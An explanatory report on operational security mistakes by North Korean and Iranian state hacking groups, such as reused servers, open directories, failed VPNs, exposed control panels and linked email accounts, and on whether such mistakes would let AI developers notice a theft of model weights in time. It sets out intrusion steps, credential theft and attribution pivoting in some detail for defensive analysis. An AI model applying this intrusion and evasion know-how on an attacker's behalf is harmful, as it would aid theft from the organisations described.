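# Operational security lapses that exposed North Korean and Iranian hackers, and what they imply for theft of AI model weights

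## Who the operators are and what counts as being caught

Operational security, or opsec, is the habits that people doing secret work use to keep outsiders from discovering or linking their identities, tools and infrastructure. Hackers working for North Korea and Iran have a poor record at it. They have used one server for several campaigns, opened accounts that led back to their real names, infected their own work computers with password-stealing malware, and left internal files where strangers could copy them. Security researchers, journalists and prosecutors have learned a great deal from these lapses.

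The lapses also bear on the theft of AI models. A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer. Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models therefore worry about theft. They might not notice a theft by North Korean or Iranian hackers, even though these hackers are often caught, because "caught" covers several different events. Some happen years after the data was taken, and often someone other than the victim discovers the hackers.

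### North Korea: the bureau, the fake recruiters and the fake employees

Most of North Korea's skilled hackers belong to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's main foreign intelligence agency. The state created it in 2009 by merging an army reconnaissance unit with ruling party branches that worked abroad, according to *Beyond Lazarus* (Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya, 2026), a joint study by the security companies Kudelski Security and Sekoia. The bureau has since become the General Reconnaissance and Information Bureau, though the old name is still more familiar. North Korea first mentioned a version of the new name in September 2025, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea presumed to expand spy agency by bolstering intelligence capability* (2025).

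The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments, describes the bureau's structure in detail in *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). The team places four hacking groups under a unit called the 110 Research Institute and uses the name Lazarus for those four only. One of them, Temp.Hermit, broke into Sony Pictures in 2014 and stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. Another, TraderTraitor, steals cryptocurrency, including about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Kimsuky belongs to a different unit of the bureau, the 63 Research Center. It is mainly an espionage group, and it tricks officials, journalists and foreign-policy researchers into giving up access to their private correspondence.

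Contagious Interview is a campaign whose place in the hierarchy the eleven governments list as unconfirmed. According to Kudelski Security's *How DPRK’s Contagious Interview Campaign Targets Developers* (2026), its operators pose as recruiters on LinkedIn, WhatsApp and Discord and draw job-seeking programmers into sham technical interviews, where they give them a coding exercise that installs malware when run. Red Hot Cyber's *PurpleBravo’s Contagious Interview* (2026) reports that the intelligence firm Recorded Future counted 3,136 internet addresses with suspected links to the campaign between August 2024 and September 2025, and 20 target organisations, including some in artificial intelligence.

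North Korea also sends out thousands of IT workers who take remote jobs under false identities and pass their salaries to the state. They work for several state bodies, including the ministries responsible for defence and atomic energy. They mainly earn wages, but a July 2026 alert from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers*, also ties them to the theft of data and cryptocurrency. Helpers in the United States and elsewhere run "laptop farms", rooms of company-issued computers that the workers control from abroad. The alert lists signs that an employer or job platform might see, such as several accounts using one internet address, or a face on a video call that does not match the identity document.

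These workers matter here because they don't need to break in. The employer gives them a login, and much of what they do with it looks like work. Clifford and colleagues found workers searching internal documents at their employers and at client firms while nominally doing their jobs. Kudelski Security observed that fake workers and hacking teams often share VPN exits, the addresses their disguised traffic appears to come from. Eleven addresses the workers used match ones Recorded Future had tied to Contagious Interview, and one matches an address linked to the Bybit theft.

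### Iran: two services and their contractors

Iran's hackers work for two main state bodies, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and the Ministry of Intelligence and Security. The Guard Corps is a military force separate from the regular army, with its own intelligence organisation. The ministry is the civilian intelligence service.

The Guard's best-known hacking group is Charming Kitten. DomainTools, a company that tracks internet infrastructure, analysed a leaked set of the group's working files and traced them to the Guard's intelligence organisation. Journalists working from leaks report that the unit's official name is Department 40. Iran International's *Charming Kitten exposed* says the Guard's counterintelligence unit created it, and Ynet's *Iran’s 'Department 40'* says it has about 60 men and women, operating as Charming Kitten, Moses Staff and Abraham's Axe.

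The ministry directs several networks of its own. It also runs public personas that pose as independent activists. One of them, Handala, claimed a destructive attack on an American medical technology company in March 2026. That month, the U.S. Justice Department announced in *Justice Department Disrupts Iranian Cyber Enabled Psychological Operations* that it had seized Handala's websites and two older ones, which investigators had linked through shared leak sites and Iranian internet addresses. One of the older sites had been used to claim thefts from Albanian government organisations in 2022.

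The Iranian government often uses contractors for hacking. The Mabna Institute, a Tehran company that two Iranians founded in about 2013, hired freelance hackers and sold their services to the Guard, other government clients and universities, according to the U.S. Attorney’s Office for the Southern District of New York in *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026). Some contractors work for more than one agency. In August 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury, in *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*, described a six-man group that hacks for the Ministry of Intelligence. Five of the six are also defendants in the Mabna case, where the client was chiefly the Guard. The Treasury also says that some of the men put their own profits first out of greed, and that two of them stole data from an Iranian telecommunications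 company.

It is uncertain how much of this apparatus survives. American and Israeli strikes in late February 2026 hit parts of both services. Writing a week later in *The Iranian Cyber Capability 2026*, Fokker and Fernández Provecho (2026) could not establish which operators were still active. Some clearly are, since in December The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign...* (2026) described a widening campaign against industrial control systems in the United States and Britain.

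### Why one group has several names

Security companies usually have only indirect evidence of a hacking group, such as malware on customers' machines, the servers that the malware contacts, and the wording of phishing emails. Analysts group activity that seems related, based on similar victims, tools, infrastructure and methods, into clusters called intrusion sets. Each company has different customers, so it sees different evidence, and it gives its clusters its own names. The group known as Charming Kitten, for example, is called Phosphorus by Microsoft and TA453 by the email-security firm Proofpoint.

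Different companies' names for these groups do not always match, because the companies draw the boundaries between groups in different places. DomainTools treats APT35 and APT42 as two names for Charming Kitten, while Fokker and Fernández Provecho describe them as two groups with different methods. Lazarus has four parts on the eleven governments' map and six in the Kudelski and Sekoia study, which adds a ransomware group and a cluster of activity by fake IT workers. In June 2026 Proofpoint found North Korean operators sending developers emails about jobs, which seems very similar to Contagious Interview. Proofpoint tracked this activity separately as UNK_DeadDrop because the approach came by email instead of LinkedIn and the malware was different (The Hacker News, 2026).

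The groups themselves also change, which adds to the confusion. North Korea keeps reorganising its units, and Google Cloud noted in 2023 that the groups had begun to share tools and targets much more than before the pandemic. A mistake attributed to "Lazarus" may therefore belong to one of several teams, and it is weak evidence about how carefully the others work.

### One intrusion, and the traces it leaves

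In a somewhat simplified example of a Contagious Interview intrusion, the operator (a person who carries out or supports the intrusion) first builds a recruiter persona with a name, a photograph, an email address and a LinkedIn profile. The operator also rents a command-and-control (C2) server, a computer used to direct malware and collect what it sends back. These steps leave traces before the victim has seen anything. LinkedIn has a record of the IP addresses used to log in to the profile, and the hosting company has a payment and a contact email. The server may also respond to anyone who connects to it.

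The persona now offers a programmer a job and sends the coding exercise. When the programmer runs it, malware installs itself and contacts the C2 server for instructions. The attack leaves a message in an inbox, a new file on a laptop and a connection to an unfamiliar address. If the laptop is the programmer's own, the employer may be unable to see any of them.

The malware copies saved passwords and the cookies that keep a browser logged in, which the operator uses to sign in to the employer's systems as the programmer. The company's records show a genuine account signing in from an unusual place, unless the operator has routed the connection through a plausible city. The operator then searches for the storage that holds the wanted files, perhaps expands the account's permissions, and gathers the files in one place. Each step can leave a log entry, but staff may not read it promptly.

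The last step is exfiltration, the transfer of the data out of the victim's network. It appears as outbound traffic, very little for a list of passwords and a lot for a large archive. The stolen files then sit on the C2 server or the operator's own machine, neither of which the victim can inspect. If either is badly secured, an outsider can find the files there.

### Four ways of being caught

Timely detection means that the victim notices the intrusion before the intruder has taken the data they want. It is the only one of the four outcomes that can prevent the theft. Later discovery means that the victim learns of the theft after the data is gone. Attribution is a judgment about which group or state was responsible, usually made by a security company or a government. The last outcome is the naming of individuals in an indictment, a sanctions notice or a researcher's article.

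In a hypothetical case, a theft might be detected, linked to North Korea and traced to a named person months apart. On 3 March a programmer at a small AI company runs a coding test sent by a fake recruiter. By 10 March the operator has found the weights of the company's newest model and copied them out over a weekend. On 2 May an engineer checking old logs notices the strange logins, and the company calls in investigators. In August a security firm recognises the operator's command-and-control (C2) server because it carries the same digital certificate as one from an earlier North Korean campaign. Researchers call it a pivot when they use a known clue to find others that share it. The next spring, prosecutors name the operator, who had once used a personal email address to register a website. Outsiders spotted at least two careless mistakes by the operator, but the thieves got the weights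 because nobody noticed the intrusion between 3 and 10 March.

The Mabna case is similar but larger. Prosecutors say the hackers sent tailored phishing emails to professors, got into about 8,000 of their accounts at 322 universities, and moved about 31.5 terabytes of research to servers outside the United States. The campaign began in about 2013 and ran until at least December 2017. Prosecutors named nine defendants in March 2018 and eight more in August 2026. The charges remain unproven, and they have not led to the recovery of any of the data.

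Identifying hackers after a theft can still help. Stolen cryptocurrency has to move through exchanges before it can be spent, so investigators who identify the thief quickly can sometimes freeze part of it. Knowing who holds stolen model weights might help a government respond or a company fix the security flaw, but it would not undo the copying.

### The claim as a chain of premises

The reassuring view concerns hackers who have already broken in; whether they could get that far is a separate question. It rests on three premises:

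1. Carelessness: these groups are careless about operational security.
2. Visibility: their carelessness leaves traces that the victim can see.
3. Timing: the victim sees those traces before the weights have left.

The argument works only if all three hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of operations involve a serious lapse, that half of those lapses leave traces the victim could see, and that the victim notices half of those in time. Carelessness would then stop one operation in five. If any of the three fails, an undetected theft might still be unlikely for another reason, such as the size of the files, but not because the hackers were careless.

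Most of the famous exposures are evidence of carelessness. DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4* reports that Charming Kitten left live servers and passwords accessible for weeks after its internal files leaked. That is strong evidence of bad habits in one unit, but not of weak technical skill, and the eleven governments rate North Korea's programme as approaching those of China and Russia in sophistication. The lapse also doesn't show how visible the group's operations were to victims, since the servers and passwords were the group's own and no victim had to see them.

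Reused servers and accounts can also help a defender notice an intrusion, but only if the defender already knows the address or persona and checks for it. Researchers can learn a lot from an operator's infected laptop or leaked workstation, but the victim usually learns nothing from it at the time. Judging whether a defender would notice a theft in time takes other evidence, namely how long intruders have stayed inside networks before anyone noticed (the dwell time) and how long a thief would need to find and move a set of weights. The research organisation RAND has tried to grade the difficulty of that task. The public record may also make operators look more careless than they are, because it contains only operations that somebody exposed, and careful operators are the most likely to be missing from it.

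## Reused and unsecured servers

A command-and-control (C2) server has to accept connections from the public internet, so researchers can connect to it too. Hacking groups mostly rent their servers from ordinary hosting companies, and they often set them up in a hurry, copy settings from one to the next, and keep using a server long after someone has published its address. Many public exposures of North Korean and Iranian operations began with one of these habits.

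### How a pivot works

A pivot starts from a clue that researchers already trust, such as the address of a server that malware on a customer's laptop contacted. The researchers list the server's features, choose one that few unrelated servers would share, and search for other servers that have it. They should find a second, independent link before attributing a match to the group. Then they can start again from the new server.

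The searches are possible because several companies scan the whole internet and keep the results. Hunt.io, whose scans led to several of the finds below, records which addresses respond, what software they run and which files they leave publicly accessible. Its analysts can see what was on a server months earlier, even if the operator has since cleaned it.

The simplest clue is a reused address. If malware from two intrusions contacts the same address, one group probably ran both. After the American software company JumpCloud published a list of addresses from a 2023 intrusion into its systems, the security company SentinelOne linked them to servers from other North Korean campaigns through what it called trivial pivots.

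Certificates are often more useful. A TLS certificate is a file that a web server presents so that browsers can check the server's name and encrypt the connection. Each certificate has a fingerprint, a code computed from its contents, so matching fingerprints show that two servers use the same certificate. A server can only use a certificate if it has the matching private key, which the owner normally keeps secret, so servers that share a certificate usually have the same owner.

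Certificates also list the domain names they cover, which helps investigators find servers hidden behind Cloudflare, a service that relays web traffic and shows visitors its own address in place of the server's. Hunt.io's *Iranian APT Infrastructure in Focus* describes a case involving Dark Scepter, which overlaps with the Iranian group APT34. Hunt.io searched its certificate records for one of the group's domain names and found it on a server outside Cloudflare. That server's web page had an odd title, "Wonders Above", and a search for the title found two more servers.

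A hash is a similar fingerprint for a file. In another search, Hunt.io's analysts began with a server already tied to MuddyWater, a group linked to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence. The server had left thousands of files open to anyone, including a program for tunnelling traffic. The program's hash matched a file on one other server, at an address nobody had reported. That server was hosted by Hosterdaddy, a company MuddyWater often rents from, which supported the link to the group. The choice of host is weak evidence by itself, because Hosterdaddy has many other customers.

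Researchers can also look at who logs in to a C2 server. Some network companies keep flow records, which show which addresses exchanged traffic and when, but not what they sent. Operators usually log in through a VPN, so the records show the VPN's exit address instead of their own. If logins to several C2 servers come from one exit address, the same people may run them all. Flow records in Team Cymru's *Unmasking DPRK Cyber Threat Actors* show that addresses the company ties to North Korea's fake IT workers often used one commercial VPN, Astrill.

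### One certificate and fifteen servers

*Iranian Botnet Exposed via Open Directory* describes how Hunt.io found a small Iranian network in early 2026, starting from an open directory, a folder on a web server that anyone on the internet can list and download. Hunt.io's scanner recorded the directory on 24 February at an address belonging to an Iranian internet provider. Analysts came across it during a routine review of exposed servers in Iran. It held 449 files.

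They first looked up the server's certificate history and found one certificate, which the scanner had first recorded ten days earlier. It covered every subdomain of a domain named server21. A search for the certificate's fingerprint found 14 more addresses, seven at the hosting company Hetzner in Finland and seven at Iranian internet providers.

The analysts then searched for the domain name instead of the fingerprint and found another server, in London, with a different certificate for the same domain. The first search could not have found it, because each certificate has its own fingerprint.

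The exposed files provided some independent evidence. A settings file on the first server configured it to forward traffic to one of the seven Finnish addresses, and subdomains of server21 pointed to several of the Iranian addresses. For the remaining addresses, the evidence is mainly the certificate, which is fairly strong because a server needs the matching private key to use it.

The directory also contained the operator's command history, a log of everything typed on the machine. The operator first set up relays for getting around Iran's internet censorship, perhaps to sell access to them, and then tried to knock a video-game server offline by flooding it with traffic. Finally, the operator used a program that logged in to other people's machines with a list of passwords and made them join such attacks. Hunt.io, rather than the machines' owners, discovered this activity. By then the operator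 had the passwords, but Hunt.io describes no theft of files.

Hunt.io concluded that the operator was a private individual or group acting without state direction, because the targets had no political value and the tools were simple. The case is a reason to be careful about attribution, since the Iranian government probably had nothing to do with the server, even though it was in Iran and held attack tools and code with notes in Farsi.

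### Where pivoting misleads

Unrelated people often use the same software and hosting company. *Inside DPRK Operations* (2025), which Hunt.io published with the security company Acronis, contains a weak pivot and a much better one. The weak one links eight servers to Lazarus because all eight offered an identical copy of FRP, a free tunnelling program, on the same port. Anyone who downloads the same release of FRP gets an identical file, and the analysts note that many groups use it, including several Chinese ones. Lazarus has used FRP before, so a connection is possible, but the evidence is thin.

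The better search started from a domain already tied to Lazarus. Its server's certificate contained an unusual machine name, and 12 addresses had certificates with that name. A shared machine name is weaker evidence than a shared certificate fingerprint, because a hosting company may copy the same Windows installation, including the machine name, for many customers. The analysts therefore checked the 12 addresses against separate malware records and found that ten had a history of Lazarus malware.

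Rented IP addresses also change hands. The open directory on MuddyWater's second server stayed up until 26 February 2026. On 2 March, Hunt.io's scanner found Sliver, a hacking tool that many groups use, running at the same address. Sliver was gone a day later, and Hunt.io could not tell whether MuddyWater or a new tenant had run it. Kudelski Security rechecked the Russian addresses it had earlier tied to North Korean workers (*DPRK Fake IT Workers*, 2026). Four had gone inactive and now appeared in different cities, and Kudelski thinks two of those may have new users.

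VPN exits are harder still to label. VPN companies rent their servers from the same few hosting firms, and thousands of ordinary customers share each exit. Kudelski Security's *Inside the Cyber Infrastructure Behind DPRK Fake IT Worker Operations* (2026) links the address 37.120.210.2 to the VPN Mullvad, while Recorded Future lists it under Astrill. Both may have been right at different times, or one may be wrong. Either way, a login from such an address is only a reason to look more closely at an account.

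Hackers sometimes plant false clues. Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained technical data copied from Lazarus malware, and researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that it was a forgery. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Hackers can also use another group's servers. In October 2019, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency reported that Turla, a Russian group, had taken over an Iranian group's infrastructure and used it to attack other victims. An investigator who correctly traced those attacks to the Iranian server would have been led to the wrong country.

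These mistakes matter most for attribution, since a company under attack can block a malicious server without knowing who runs it. But outdated or carelessly compiled lists of server addresses produce false alarms, which make useful warnings easy to miss.

### When the VPN fails

JumpCloud sells software that companies use to manage their employees' devices and logins. More than 200,000 organisations use it, so hackers who break into JumpCloud might be able to reach many of them. The company's head of security, Phan (2023), in *[Security Update] June 20 Incident Details and Remediation*, described how North Korean hackers got in. On 20 June 2023 an engineer fell for a targeted phishing message and downloaded malicious code. On 22 June the hackers used the engineer's access to get into other systems, where they set up jobs to run later. JumpCloud's security tools flagged the engineer's account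 early on 23 June, and staff cut off its access.

The intruders had prepared for that. On 27 June, the same day one of their jobs ran, they inserted commands into a database telling customers' devices to download malware. Staff noticed the job that day but did not find the database change until 5 July, by which time the malware had gone to fewer than ten devices at fewer than five customers. Phan mentions no theft of data from JumpCloud itself. The company noticed the intruders within three days, which is fast, but they still got the access to customers they apparently wanted.

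Mandiant, an incident-response company owned by Google, separately discovered the intruders' VPN mistake while investigating the aftermath. It found that the hackers worked through relay boxes, computers under their control that pass traffic along, and normally also used a commercial VPN to hide their own address. According to The Hacker News (2023), Mandiant said that North Korean operators had connected without the VPN many times. The VPNs themselves also "occasionally fail", Mandiant said, as quoted by TechTarget. In this case Mandiant saw a direct connection to a relay box from a block of addresses in Ryugyong-dong, a district of Pyongyang. It also saw one of the group's machines log in to a Pyongyang address. According to Duo, Mandiant judged this to be an accident because the connection was so brief.

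A North Korean address is a strong clue, since the country's main block contains only 1,024 of them. But JumpCloud detected the intruders through odd behaviour by an employee's account, which its tools had flagged, and its own logs would ordinarily have shown only the relay. Investigators did not need the address to identify the country either. Axios' *North Korean hackers linked to U.S. IT firm breach* (2023) reports that both CrowdStrike, a security company that was helping JumpCloud, and a researcher at SentinelOne had named North Korea by 21 July. Mandiant published its findings three days later.

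In 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX learned more about a group of operators without suffering an intrusion. A stranger on LinkedIn invited one of its employees to work on a marketplace for digital collectibles. The employee recognised the pattern and told the security team, which describes the case in *Beyond the Pond Phish*. The stranger had sent code, which the team searched for a command that runs downloaded text as a program. They found it within minutes. The download was a password stealer that resembled known North Korean malware. It also sent a description of each infected machine, including its user name and internet address, to an online database.

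The database was on Supabase, a commercial service whose customers often forget to restrict who can read their data. The team tried to read it and got 37 records. Some came from the operators' own machines, on which they had been testing their malware. A user named Victor usually connected through a VPN, but one record showed an ordinary China Mobile IP address in the city of Jiaxing. BitMEX thinks Victor forgot to turn on the VPN and that this was his real address.

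From 14 May 2025, a BitMEX program regularly checked the database for new records. It collected 856 records from 174 combinations of user and machine, and BitMEX attributes 11 of those combinations to the operators. BitMEX could also chart the operators' working hours. The attempt on BitMEX failed because an employee was suspicious, and the company lost nothing. The other victims in the database had been infected, because a machine appeared there only once the malware was running on it.

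BitMEX also argues that the people who send the fake job offers make many basic mistakes, but it suspects that more skilled operators take over once a victim has let them in. In the Bybit theft, an employee of the wallet company Safe ran malicious code, and the intruders then entered Safe's cloud account and rewrote part of the wallet's website. If BitMEX is right, the operators who work inside a valuable network may be more careful than Victor.

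Recorded Future's *PurpleBravo's Targeting of the IT Software Supply Chain* (2026) maps logins to similar infrastructure on a larger scale. It covers Contagious Interview, which the company calls PurpleBravo. The analysts watched traffic to the campaign's C2 servers and found 151 Astrill exit addresses from which operators had administered the servers. A single exit sometimes connected to as many as six servers. In July and August 2025, the servers also received connections from China that didn't go through Astrill, from 16 blocks of 256 addresses each. Some of these were in Changchun and Siping, in Jilin province, which borders North Korea.

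Seven of the VPN addresses that BitMEX published are among Recorded Future's 151, and Victor's Chinese address is in one of the 16 blocks. BitMEX was reading a database and Recorded Future was watching traffic, so the overlap makes both lists more credible. The match on the Chinese block is weaker evidence because the block belongs to a large phone company and serves many people. Silent Push, another security company, found 27 Astrill addresses in logs from Lazarus infrastructure, next to test entries that the operators had made.

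Defenders can use such lists before a theft. Recorded Future advises companies to keep a watchlist of Astrill addresses. At a company where nobody has a reason to use Astrill, an employee login from one of those addresses would justify a phone call. Recorded Future also identified likely victims, but it did so from their traffic with C2 servers, so malware was probably already running on their machines. It did not establish what the operators had taken.

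When a North Korean hacker's VPN fails, the exposed address isn't always in North Korea. Trend Micro found North Korean activity coming from Russian addresses in Khasan, a mile from the North Korean border, and in Khabarovsk. The operators hid these addresses behind VPNs, proxies and rented remote desktops, so an analyst who gets past one layer may find another.

In July 2026, Kudelski Security compared two clusters of North Korean operators, using data that password-stealing malware had taken from operators' own computers. Cluster A appears to take some care to protect the source addresses of its C2 operations, while Cluster B makes much less effort. Researchers attributed one of Cluster B's addresses, 175.45.178.222, to North Korean hackers more than five years ago, and the team still uses it, sometimes with no VPN or proxy. The address is in the same block that Mandiant saw in the JumpCloud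 case.

Kudelski Security was studying the operators' network and did not tie this habit to a particular theft, so no victim's reaction can be checked. The difference between the clusters still matters, because a company that watched for connections from that block might catch Cluster B when its operators were careless but would probably miss Cluster A every time.

### Open directories

Open directories usually result from a convenient way to transfer files. An operator who wants to move tools onto a hacked machine, or stolen files off it, can turn any folder into a small website with a one-line command. The site requires no password and lists everything in the folder to anyone who connects. Operators who forget to shut it down after the transfer, or leave it running for later use, may expose their whole working folder.

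In May 2020, IBM's security researchers found more than 40 gigabytes of files on a server belonging to an Iranian group that overlaps with Charming Kitten. A misconfigured security setting had left the server open for about three days. The files included nearly five hours of screen recordings, apparently made to train new operators, that showed how to download contacts, photos and stored files from a hijacked email account. The recordings also showed operators copying data from victims who included a member of the US Navy and an officer in the Greek navy, so those thefts had already happened when IBM found the recordings.

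In April 2026, Hunt.io's scanner came closer to catching a theft in progress. *Iranian-Nexus Operation Against Oman's Government* describes a rented server in the United Arab Emirates with two open directories. On 8 April, the scanner recorded the first, which contained tools for attacks on the Omani police's visa website, the tax authority and other targets. On 10 April, it recorded the second, the operator's main working folder, which held 211 files.

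File names in the second directory refer to 12 Omani government bodies that the operator targeted, but the files document a substantial theft at only one, the Ministry of Justice and Legal Affairs. The operator had planted a web shell there, which is a hidden page that runs commands on the server hosting it. Logs from 10 April show the operator mapping the ministry's databases, especially court judgments and case files, and then copying 26,596 user records, including staff email addresses and login details. In the same session, the operator took the Windows files that store scrambled passwords.

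The ministry's copy of Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, blocked a scheduled task that would have helped the operator keep access, and the operator never tried it again. According to notes in the operator's code, something had flagged an earlier version of one tool, so the next version ran in memory without leaving a file on the disk. Neither obstacle prevented the theft, and if anyone at the ministry read the alerts, this did not affect the session in the logs.

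An outsider could conceivably have warned the ministry in time, since the scanner recorded the first directory two days before that session. But an analyst would have had to examine the recorded files first, and Hunt.io did not publish its account until after 24 April. Hunt.io did not name a group. The methods resemble those of APT34 and MuddyWater, but Hunt.io found no malware or server linking the operation to either.

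Hunt.io's second large find that spring came much later in the attack. Ababil of Minab, a pro-Iranian persona, appeared on Telegram in late March 2026 and claimed to have attacked LA Metro, Los Angeles County's public transport agency. The agency confirmed a breach on 2 April. On 28 April Hunt.io's scanner recorded an open directory on a server in the Netherlands, which turned out to be where the group collected its stolen files.

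*Ababil of Minab Exposed* reports that the directory held 2,238 files, about 5 gigabytes in total. The LA Metro folder contained 107 database backups dated 9 to 15 March, personnel records, and notes on the agency's control systems. When the scanner first recorded the directory, the backups were at least six weeks old, and the group had boasted about the attack a month earlier. The analysts identified the server by searching their records for file names, hashes and a certificate detail from a report that another company, Gambit Security, published on 26 May.

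The operators had made some effort to hide. Their program for receiving stolen files redirected anyone who requested an unknown page to the FBI's website, but another port on the same machine listed all the files.

The folders identified several other victims whose names Gambit had withheld, including an Israeli college and a Turkish insurance broker. Publishing the find could help such organisations work out what they had lost, though it could not recover the files.

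The command history on this server also showed that the operator had copied files from a second machine. In August 2025, that machine's address had carried the certificate of a fake trauma-support website for Israeli soldiers. Gambit cites this link as part of its evidence that the campaign was run by Black Shadow, a group it says works for the Ministry of Intelligence. Hunt.io says the link makes an Iranian operator more likely but has not confirmed the attribution to Black Shadow. Its caution seems right, because a rented address can easily pass to another customer in eight months.

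### Exposed control panels

Operators who handle many infections at once use panels, which are more convenient than a folder. A panel is a website for controlling infected machines and looking through stolen data. Its front end is the code that draws the pages, which runs in the visitor's browser, so the server has to send it out. Its back end holds the data and should respond only to users who have logged in. Someone without a password can often still download the front end and see what the panel is for.

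Expel, a company that monitors networks for intrusions, investigated a set of these panels after North Korean malware infected a customer's machine in October 2025. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) describes how Hutchins traced the malware's servers and found the first panel, for browsing stolen passwords, on an unprotected file server. Other panels let operators see a victim's screen or search their files. Hutchins rebuilt the panels on his own computer by writing a substitute back end and filling it with invented data.

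One panel, unlike the rest, listed cryptocurrency wallets and their balances, grouped by team and team member, but had no way to spend from them. Each team had one login, and an administrator could see all the teams. Hutchins concluded that managers used the panel to track how much their staff were stealing.

Then a configuration mistake exposed the panel's database as well, and Expel obtained the records. They listed 31 campaign numbers and six teams. The group has 31 operators if each campaign number belongs to one person, but Hutchins is not certain that each one does. The records covered 26,584 wallets from 2,726 infected developer computers. Wallets that entered the system between January and March 2026 held up to $12 million.

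The database listed what the operators had already taken, so its exposure could not prevent those thefts. It is less clear how much money they got. Security devices protect many of the wallets, and the panel did not store the keys needed to spend from them. Expel could confirm only that funds from at least 13 wallets had reached an address North Korea is known to use.

Most of the victims were individuals on personal computers, often without any security software. In a few cases, people opened the fake coding test on a work computer running a leading endpoint-detection product, which monitors the computer for suspicious activity. These products did not flag the malware when it started. It was written in programming languages the victims used every day, so it looked like a developer's ordinary work. Hutchins writes that alerts came "much later", after the products' makers had added rules for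 connections to the operators' server addresses.

The reuse of servers therefore exposed these infections to the employers, but only after someone else had found the servers and the malware had had time to copy passwords. A defender with an up-to-date list of known servers could detect infections sooner. In March 2026 somebody tampered with fast-draft, an add-on for a popular code editor, so that it installed malware on its users' machines. The malware connected to a server that Hutchins had already attributed to the same North Korean group. A developer with the same name as the add-on's author had been infected on 9 March, nine days before the tampering became public.

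Any company that blocked the addresses on Expel's list would have cut the malicious add-on off from that server. The malware constantly keeps a connection to its server open, so a single command on an infected computer will show whether the computer is connected to a listed address. But the operators can rent a new server at any time, and some look up their own servers in security companies' databases to see whether anyone has noticed them.

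## Reused accounts and documents that identified individuals

Investigators who trace one of a group's servers usually reach another rented server, typically under a false name. To identify a person, they have to find a link between the operator's false identity and the real one. Operators mostly create these links by taking shortcuts, such as using an old email account to open a new one or writing a ransom note on an office computer.

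### From an intrusion to a person

Email providers ask new customers for a recovery address, a second account that can receive a password reset link. An operator who needs many personas may give the same recovery address for several of them. Someone with access to the provider's records can then link those personas to each other and to the older account behind them. Providers also recognise returning phones and browsers, often with a cookie, so their records show when one device has logged in to two accounts. A VPN does not prevent this, because it changes the IP address but not the cookie.

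Files can also help identify the people who made them. Office software stores metadata in each document, typically the time of creation and the author's name as set on the computer. A compiler can leave a debug string in the program it builds, and that string may include the programmer's user name. If the user name is a nickname, it may also appear on a forum or in an email address, and the email address may appear next to a real name in a website's registration record. A company register may then show where that person works.

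Private researchers can follow clues in files and public registers, but they normally need the provider's cooperation to get recovery addresses and device records. Police can compel that cooperation with a warrant or court order. Provider records are also harder to fake, because making a stranger's phone log in to a hacker's account is much harder than typing a stranger's name into a document.

### The case against Park Jin Hyok

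In September 2018 the United States announced charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, over the attack on Sony Pictures, the theft from Bangladesh's central bank, and WannaCry, ransomware that locked files on computers around the world in May 2017. *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), written by an FBI agent, sets out the evidence. Investigators used about 100 search warrants, covering about 1,000 email and social media accounts, and sent about 85 formal requests for evidence to other countries.

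The chain of accounts begins with a Facebook user called Andoson David. In September 2014 he posted links on the pages of actors in *The Interview*, a Sony comedy featuring a fictional Kim Jong Un. The links were presented as nude photographs but led to malware. The user had registered with a Gmail account, tty198410. Another Gmail account, watsonhenny, had tty198410 as its secondary address, and the same device logged in to both on 13 November 2014, eleven days before the attack on Sony became public. A third account, yardgen, shared devices with both.

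On 29 January 2015, yardgen sent job applications to 16 addresses at Bangladesh Bank. Within four weeks, at least three of the bank's computers had tried to download the supposed CV. By March, the intruders had a backdoor in the bank's network, malware that let them return at will, and in February 2016 they sent the fraudulent payment orders. When the first email arrived, Google's records already connected yardgen to the persona that had targeted Sony, but the bank had no access to those records.

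In the days before the transfers, the intruders tried to log in to the bank's payment system with the name of a currency exchange in South America. Shields thinks they were running both intrusions at once and mixed them up. They deleted some evidence of their login attempts, but investigators found the rest after the money had gone. The bank could have noticed this careless mistake before the transfers, but apparently nobody looked.

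Shared code and a hacked computer link WannaCry to the group's other attacks. An early version of WannaCry and malware found at Sony and at a bank in the Philippines all contained the same unusual data table, used to disguise their traffic as ordinary encrypted web traffic. Other people could have copied the code, but Shields argues that copying this much would have been hard without the original source code. A hacked computer in Saudi Arabia controlled malware that spread a later version of WannaCry. In August 2015, the group had used the same computer to create a Gmail account that sent phishing emails to banks in Bangladesh.

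The recovery address for tty198410 was a Hotmail account in the name of Kim Hyon Woo. The same name appears on several other accounts the group used, and the FBI concluded that it was an alias. Park used his own name because he had a legitimate job in the Chinese city of Dalian. His employer, Chosun Expo, did ordinary programming for foreign clients and, according to the complaint, earned money for a North Korean hacking organisation called Lab 110. In January 2011 one client received from a manager's account Park's CV, which included his photograph, date of birth and university.

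Investigators found these links between the accounts in Park's name, or closely tied to him, and those of Kim Hyon Woo:

- tty198410 kept a password-protected archive in online storage. The only other account with permission to edit it was ttykim1018, one of the accounts Park used for his Chosun Expo work.
- ttykim1018 had 41 contacts and had set up read receipts for two of them. One was tty198410, and the other was an account registered to Jin Hyok Park.
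- Another of Park's accounts had Kim's Hotmail address in its address book.
- In September 2012, someone sent an email headed "From Jin Hyok" through a proxy service that the hackers otherwise used to hide their logins to operational accounts.

The shared archive is probably the strongest of these, since both users needed the password. The recovery addresses and shared devices are similarly strong evidence that the personas belonged together. An entry in an address book shows only that two people were in touch. Other evidence in the complaint is circumstantial. Park's CV lists Visual C++, the programming tool behind much North Korean malware, but many programmers could have listed it. The image that appeared on Sony's disabled computers came from a machine set to North Korea's time zone, which South Korea and Japan also used at the time.

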